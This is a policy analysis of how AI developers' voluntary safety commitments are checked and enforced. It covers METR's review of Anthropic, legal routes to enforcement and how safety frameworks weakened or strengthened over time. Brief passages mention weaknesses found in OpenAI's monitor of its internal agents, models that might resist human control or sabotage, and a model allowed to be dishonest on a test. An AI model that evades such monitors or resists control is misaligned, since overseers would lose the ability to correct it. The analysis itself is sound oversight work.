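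### What METR found at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and describes independence as holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially.

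METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports on its models' risks. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence that had appeared since.

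METR published two more reviews on 5 November. One examined what Anthropic's August report said about the same risk. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

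METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, and the finding does not prove that it broke a promise. But the public could not see how close that estimate was to two, or how unsure the company was, until an outsider read both versions.

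In the other review, METR staff examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, but did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

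The main estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. Other researchers therefore cannot examine that evidence to decide which version of the estimate they find more convincing.

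Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, though the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. METR had the right to say where redactions affected its findings, which at least tells readers what they are missing. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". If a public authority or a second evaluator could read the full version, it could check METR's work while the redacted information stayed confidential.

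Anthropic also limited what METR examined. The two had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. An evaluator with a legal right to the data could have completed it.

SE Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too small, its staff had close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. METR has disclosed such ties, and also that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

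The November reviews count against the strongest version of this criticism, since METR published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. The point about authority is harder to answer. METR took no payment, but it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. For an evaluator whose work depends on access, the risk of losing it may be as strong a reason for leniency as money.

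METR has also tested safeguards at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise with the nonprofit Redwood Research, METR found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use. METR has not verified this, but could do so by repeating the exercise.

### Who decides that a company broke its promise

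Suppose an auditor finds that the developer in the opening example tested for only three days. The developer might reply that its new tests were fast enough to cover in three days what used to take two weeks. Someone has to decide whether the shorter testing is good enough.

If a company breaches the EU code, the Commission can supervise it more closely, but can fine it only if it also infringed the AI Act. In California, the attorney general can sue a large developer for not following its own framework, and a court decides the case. Under the accord, nobody outside the company decides whether it has broken its commitments, though the White House task force could publicly criticise the company.

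Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. If releasing the model eleven days early earns the developer $20 million, a single $1 million penalty under California's law would not make it wait, even if detection were certain. A European fine of €200 million could, even with a one-in-five chance of detection, because the expected fine would be €40 million. Losing lighter paperwork requirements would deter the developer much less than the European fine or a delay to its next model.

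### Deception law

If a voluntary scheme has no penalties of its own, existing law may provide them. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive promises under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In 2023, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, the commission warned that it would closely monitor what generative AI companies said in public. It must show that a promise was likely to mislead customers and mattered to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A bank that bought the model because of the promised two weeks of testing would be a better witness than someone who uses it for recipes.

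The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It obtains an order, and the company faces penalties for breaking it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. For an AI developer, a first case might therefore bring little more than legal fees and embarrassment, but the resulting order would make later promises much more expensive to break.

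The FTC has used Section 5 against AI companies. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the commission alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. States have similar laws. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's claims about how rarely its AI made errors in hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Both cases concerned product advertising, not safety commitments made to a government.

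California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack comes closer, because it concerns what the company said about its safety testing. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If a misleading statement reached 10,000 customers, the penalty could be $2,500 if the court counts the statement as one violation, or $25 million if it counts one violation per customer.

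Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, and a commission of his own appointees may be reluctant to sue companies over a pledge he negotiated. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, so they are more likely to enforce the accord if a signatory ignores it.

### Securities law

A company can also face penalties for misleading investors about safety. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash. An AI developer could face a similar case if it told investors that it tested every model for two weeks while its executives knew it did not.

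Investors who sue generally have to show that the statement was false and important, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "we take safety seriously". US law also gives listed companies some protection for predictions and plans that include meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Developers preparing to go public therefore have particular reason to describe their safety practices accurately.

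The SEC's first cases over exaggerated AI claims, in March 2024, were much smaller. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. As in the FTC's case against DoNotPay, the firms had overstated what their technology could do, and no safety promise was at issue.

### Contract law

A public pledge is usually a poor basis for a contract claim. A contract generally requires each side to give or promise something in exchange, and its terms must be clear enough for a court to apply. The accord contains no promise from the government, and members of the public who are not parties to it would have trouble enforcing it.

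Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI shows how uncertain such claims can be. In February 2024 Musk sued the company, which he had helped found, for breaking a "founding agreement" to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed. Musk withdrew the suit in June and filed another in federal court in August.

Governments and large customers can avoid this problem by writing the promise into a purchase agreement. A public agency could require a developer to complete two weeks of tests and hand over the logs, or refund part of the price. Evaluators could also use contracts to secure access to particular records and limit what the developer may redact. This would work only for buyers or evaluators that the developer does not want to lose.

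### Negligence

Someone injured by an AI model could use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. A safety practice that most developers have adopted can also count against a developer that has not. Wildeford cites van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who argue that existing law could cover careless development, AI systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways, and missing safeguards against misuse.

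The evidence can also help a developer that followed a widely accepted code, since the developer could argue that it acted as a careful company would. But a court does not have to treat the industry's usual practice as sufficient. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still found the owners at fault. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent even if the developer had kept every promise in a weak code.

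An injured person would still have to prove that the breach caused the harm, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. If a criminal used the model in the opening example to attack a hospital, the patients would have to show that the eleven missing days of tests would probably have revealed the danger and led the developer to prevent it.

A lawsuit over a teenager's death will test how courts use an AI company's own rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging negligence among other things. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its published guidelines on how its models should respond to users who talk about suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. OpenAI set these guidelines itself, but a code agreed with a government could serve as evidence in the same way. A developer whose lawyers expect this may try to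 promise less.

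## Whether the promised standard rises, stays fixed or falls

A developer that fears a lawsuit over a broken promise can rewrite the promise. Its compliance record then improves even if its safety practices do not. Judging an exchange of leniency for commitments therefore requires tracking how the promised standard changes from one version to the next.

### How the EU code changed during drafting

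*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that thirteen experts led the drafting of the EU code over eleven months and that more than 1,000 participants commented on successive versions. Between the first draft in November 2024 and the final text in July 2025, the safety chapter became more precise in some places and less demanding in others.

| Provision | First draft | Final code | Change |
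|---|---|---|---|
| Named systemic risks | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | Four that every company must assess, plus a duty to look for others | Shorter list |
| Outside evaluation before release | Enough independent expert testing | Required, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company can find no qualified evaluator | Weaker |
| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment to provide channels and protection | A reference to existing EU law, with non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |
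| Serious incidents | A general promise to report | First reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Stronger |

In March 2025 the third draft of the code moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made the protection of fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final code partly addresses this objection by requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, but it does not require them to assess discrimination for every model.

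The final code also no longer lists automated AI research separately. Automated AI research is now one of the capabilities that companies consider when they look for sources of risk, so they do not necessarily have to set a limit for it.

The change on whistleblowers matters most outside Europe. Soder and Prović point out that the EU whistleblower directive probably would not protect employees in the United States, where most of the largest signatories do their research.

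Companies had better access to the drafters than their critics did. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, reported in April 2025 that model providers had been invited to separate workshops with the drafters. Civil-society groups mostly took part in large online meetings, where they could vote on which questions the drafters should answer. Google and Meta had complained publicly that the drafts went beyond the AI Act.

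The weaker provisions on evaluation and discrimination suited the providers, but their access alone does not prove that they caused the changes. The code could only explain duties already in the Act, so the drafters had a legal reason to remove anything that seemed to add new ones. The parliamentarians' protest may also have had an effect, since the duty to look for risks to fundamental rights stayed in the code afterward.

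### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company can change its safety framework without consulting outsiders. Fortune (2025) reported that until April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI then replaced this ceiling with a rule that, before release, a model with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

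The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old ceiling applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Both versions allowed OpenAI to release a model with dangerous capabilities if it could control them, but the new test depends more on judgement. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders advises whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also introduced a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

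Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 4. The clause could let OpenAI drop to 5. The condition about overall risk may offer little protection here, because once one dangerous model is widely available, a second adds less danger. If other developers adopted the same clause, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them.

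OpenAI said it revised its framework in 2025 to focus on the most important risks and to give clearer guidance on safeguards as models improve. It removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would instead rely on its rules on model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Three months later, the EU code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must assess. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk closely related to the one it had just removed, which is good evidence that a code can raise a baseline.

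In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control. It said the revision drew on lessons from using earlier versions. But since February 2025 the framework had warned that whether the company adopted the protections it described might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company reasoned that society benefits fully only if all developers adopt them.

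Meta's framework, first published in February 2025, ties its standard to rivals less directly. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the framework's critical threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. According to wording quoted by METR, the threshold depends on how far the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that helps someone build a weapon could therefore fall below the threshold if a competitor's model already offers the same help.

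xAI published a draft in February 2025 that covered only future models and said it would produce a revised version within three months. It took six. The new version set numerical limits, but one of them allowed a model to be dishonest in almost half the cases on a standard test. Grok 4, already on the market, scored about 43%. A number makes a promise easier to check, but this one required no improvement.

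### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. From 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

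Anthropic made smaller changes to its policy when compliance became difficult. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of outside users. Both explanations are plausible, but each change also made the policy easier to meet.

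In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the central reason. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave the further reason that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that the federal government had moved slowly on safety and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had passed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

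Anthropic's change to its threshold for automated research shows how difficult such changes are to judge. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that the model's risks were acceptable. On 10 February, Anthropic said its newest model had not reached this level but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, based on a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Experience had shown that the old threshold was hard to measure, but Anthropic was also close to having to make this case. It had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which addressed some of the same issues.

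The new policy kept all existing safeguards and added two kinds of publication. Risk Reports explain why Anthropic considers a model's dangers acceptable, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company does not promise to meet. Anthropic still commits to delay development in some circumstances:

- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead.
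- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither rule applies if several companies are close together and one is careless, which is the situation most likely to cause a race. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but it has no obligation to pause in this situation.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision but came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

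Nine months later, Anthropic did more than its policy required. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

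These steps are evidence that a weaker promise doesn't always lead to weaker practice. They also show that a developer can slow down alone, at least for a while, although chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Reputation and politics may also have influenced the decision, since Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when support for new restrictions was growing.

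Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more optimistic account of how the baseline rises. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits and customers choose the company with better safety practices, and its rivals copy those practices. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages rivals to build dangerous models faster, and considers even Anthropic's best practices inadequate. Companies that copy one another can also follow a rival that weakens its safety practices.

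Anthropic's non-binding roadmap has had at least one success. The company aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of defeating its own safeguards that would match the combined efforts of its outside bug hunters. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

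### OpenAI's framework under pressure

OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026, when it could not yet rule out critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model the company had placed at the critical level.

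OpenAI's tighter safeguards included new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

In August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. A company learns most about a threshold when a model approaches it, so this is a sensible time for a revision, but it is also when a weaker rule would save the most money. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

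### From published framework to statutory duty

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, Anthropic published the first one that September, and other leading developers soon did the same. The Seoul commitments spread the practice to more companies. California's SB 53 then required every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York and Illinois followed, and the EU code included a similar commitment.

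This is the clearest example of voluntary promises becoming law, but the new rules mostly required leading companies to do things that at least one of them already did or had promised to do.

| Requirement | Earlier voluntary practice | What the rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk (California) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had done so | A duty to follow it, with penalties |
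| Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached (EU code) | The same four had thresholds, mostly described in words | A common format and disclosure to the AI Office |
| Undergo a yearly outside audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of its main procedures | A duty for every large developer, with a published report |

Soder and Prović similarly see the EU code as giving legal weight to emerging international norms. They also find it more specific than earlier commitments about what companies must test, when, and how they must document the results. For leading companies, the main change was that a broken promise could now have legal consequences, while companies that had never published a framework had to do more.

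SB 53 does not prevent a developer from lowering its standard, but if the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic removed its pause promise less than two months after the law took effect.

Developers have also begun to separate their legal obligations from their wider promises. Anthropic covers its statutory duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose, while saying that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Separate documents are practical because laws define catastrophic risk in different ways and require details that would clutter a general policy.

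But because the two documents are separate, California may be able to enforce only the narrower one under SB 53. A company that broke a promise made only in its wider policy could argue that SB 53 did not cover it, and the state would then have to rely on deception law. Yet if every public promise became legally binding, companies might stop making ambitious ones. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by setting minimum requirements itself, as the FRONTIER Act would, so that the legal standard did not depend on what each company put in its framework.

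### Standards written around current practice

Drafters often base commitments on what companies already do, because they know it is feasible, but such commitments can soon be out of date. The EU code therefore requires "state of the art" safety measures in several places without listing them all, so that its requirements can rise as methods improve. But the leading developers largely determine the state of the art. If they all stopped using an expensive test, a regulator would find it harder to insist on it.

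Japan has used a more concrete version of the idea for consumer products since 1999. Under its Top Runner programme, the government bases a target on the most efficient product on the market, and every manufacturer's average must reach it some years later. Refrigerators became about 55% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with an expected 30% or so. This suggests that a standard can keep moving, although manufacturers beat the target so easily that it may have been too low.

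An AI authority could likewise identify the best current practice in areas such as model security and give other developers a deadline for matching it. Anthropic already promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it does not promise to delay a model while it does so. Safety practices are harder to compare than refrigerators, so the authority would need access to confidential records.

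### Sunk costs and leniency that depends on improvement

Once a company has built its tests, forms and staff around a standard, changing the standard costs it money. It may therefore defend even a weak standard, especially one that new competitors find expensive to meet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on "consensus safeguards today" and strengthening them as capabilities evolve. This would produce rules sooner than waiting for perfect ones, but strengthening them later would require overcoming resistance from companies that had adapted to the first version.

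One answer is to offer leniency only while a company keeps improving. Britain tried this from 2001, when it introduced a tax on businesses' energy use and gave energy-intensive industries an 80% discount if they agreed to efficiency targets. *The Impact of a Carbon Tax on Manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compared plants that paid the full tax with plants that got the discount. To correct for companies choosing whether to join, it used differences in which plants were eligible.

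Plants that paid the full tax cut their electricity use by more than 20% relative to those with the discount, with no significant loss of jobs. The targets therefore achieved less than the tax they replaced. Making leniency conditional is not enough if companies can negotiate targets they would nearly have met anyway. Performance Track had a related problem, since the EPA never decided how much progress members had to make.

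### Deemed compliance and legal floors

When one authority accepts another's standard, it also takes on any weakness in that standard. Illinois's SB 3444 would have let a developer qualify for its liability shield by accepting the EU code's safety requirements. If the EU had later weakened the code, developers could have qualified for the shield by doing less, without any vote in Illinois. A stronger code could likewise have required them to do more, so the arrangement is most dangerous when an authority cannot refuse a weaker version of the standard it relies on.

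A legal floor avoids this by setting a minimum that other authorities may exceed. Amodei argues that a federal AI law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Anthropic might benefit from stricter rules that its rivals find harder to meet, but those rules would bind Anthropic too.

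American car pollution law shows that a state can test a standard above the national floor, but only as long as the national government allows it. California adopted the country's first tailpipe standards in 1966, and national standards followed. Congress then generally barred states from setting their own standards but let California seek permission for stricter ones, which other states could copy, and more than a dozen did. In June 2025, however, Congress and President Trump revoked permission for several of California's newer rules.

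### Lost political pressure

After a government announces an agreement, legislators and journalists tend to stop paying attention. A review date can renew their interest, but authorities miss deadlines. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency set a standard for fine dust and soot in 1987 and had not completed the next review when the American Lung Association sued. A court ordered it to finish, and in 1997 it adopted a stricter standard. The deadline worked because an outside group could enforce it. The AI Office has promised to review the EU code at least every two years, but critics would have more trouble forcing it to do so. A review can also lower a standard. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years.

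An expiry clause puts more pressure on the companies, because they lose their protection if nobody acts. In 1957 Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, initially for ten years. It has renewed the limit ever since, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. Each renewal gave Congress a chance to ask for more in return. In 1975 it made every operator share the cost of a serious accident at another company's plant, and in 1988 it raised each operator's share substantially. By renewing the limit for 40 years, Congress gave up most of its chances to ask for more.

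Germany's 1991 packaging law included an automatic penalty. It required deposits on disposable drinks containers if the share of drinks sold in refillable ones fell below 72%. The share stayed close to that level until 1997, when it fell below. Recounts and lawsuits then delayed the deposits until 2003. The penalty took effect without a new political campaign, but companies gained years by disputing the measurement.

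For AI, a trigger would be harder to dispute if it depended on a simple fact. A government could set a rule in advance that if any signatory fails to give a regulator a completed outside audit by a fixed date, all signatories must be audited by evaluators the regulator chooses.
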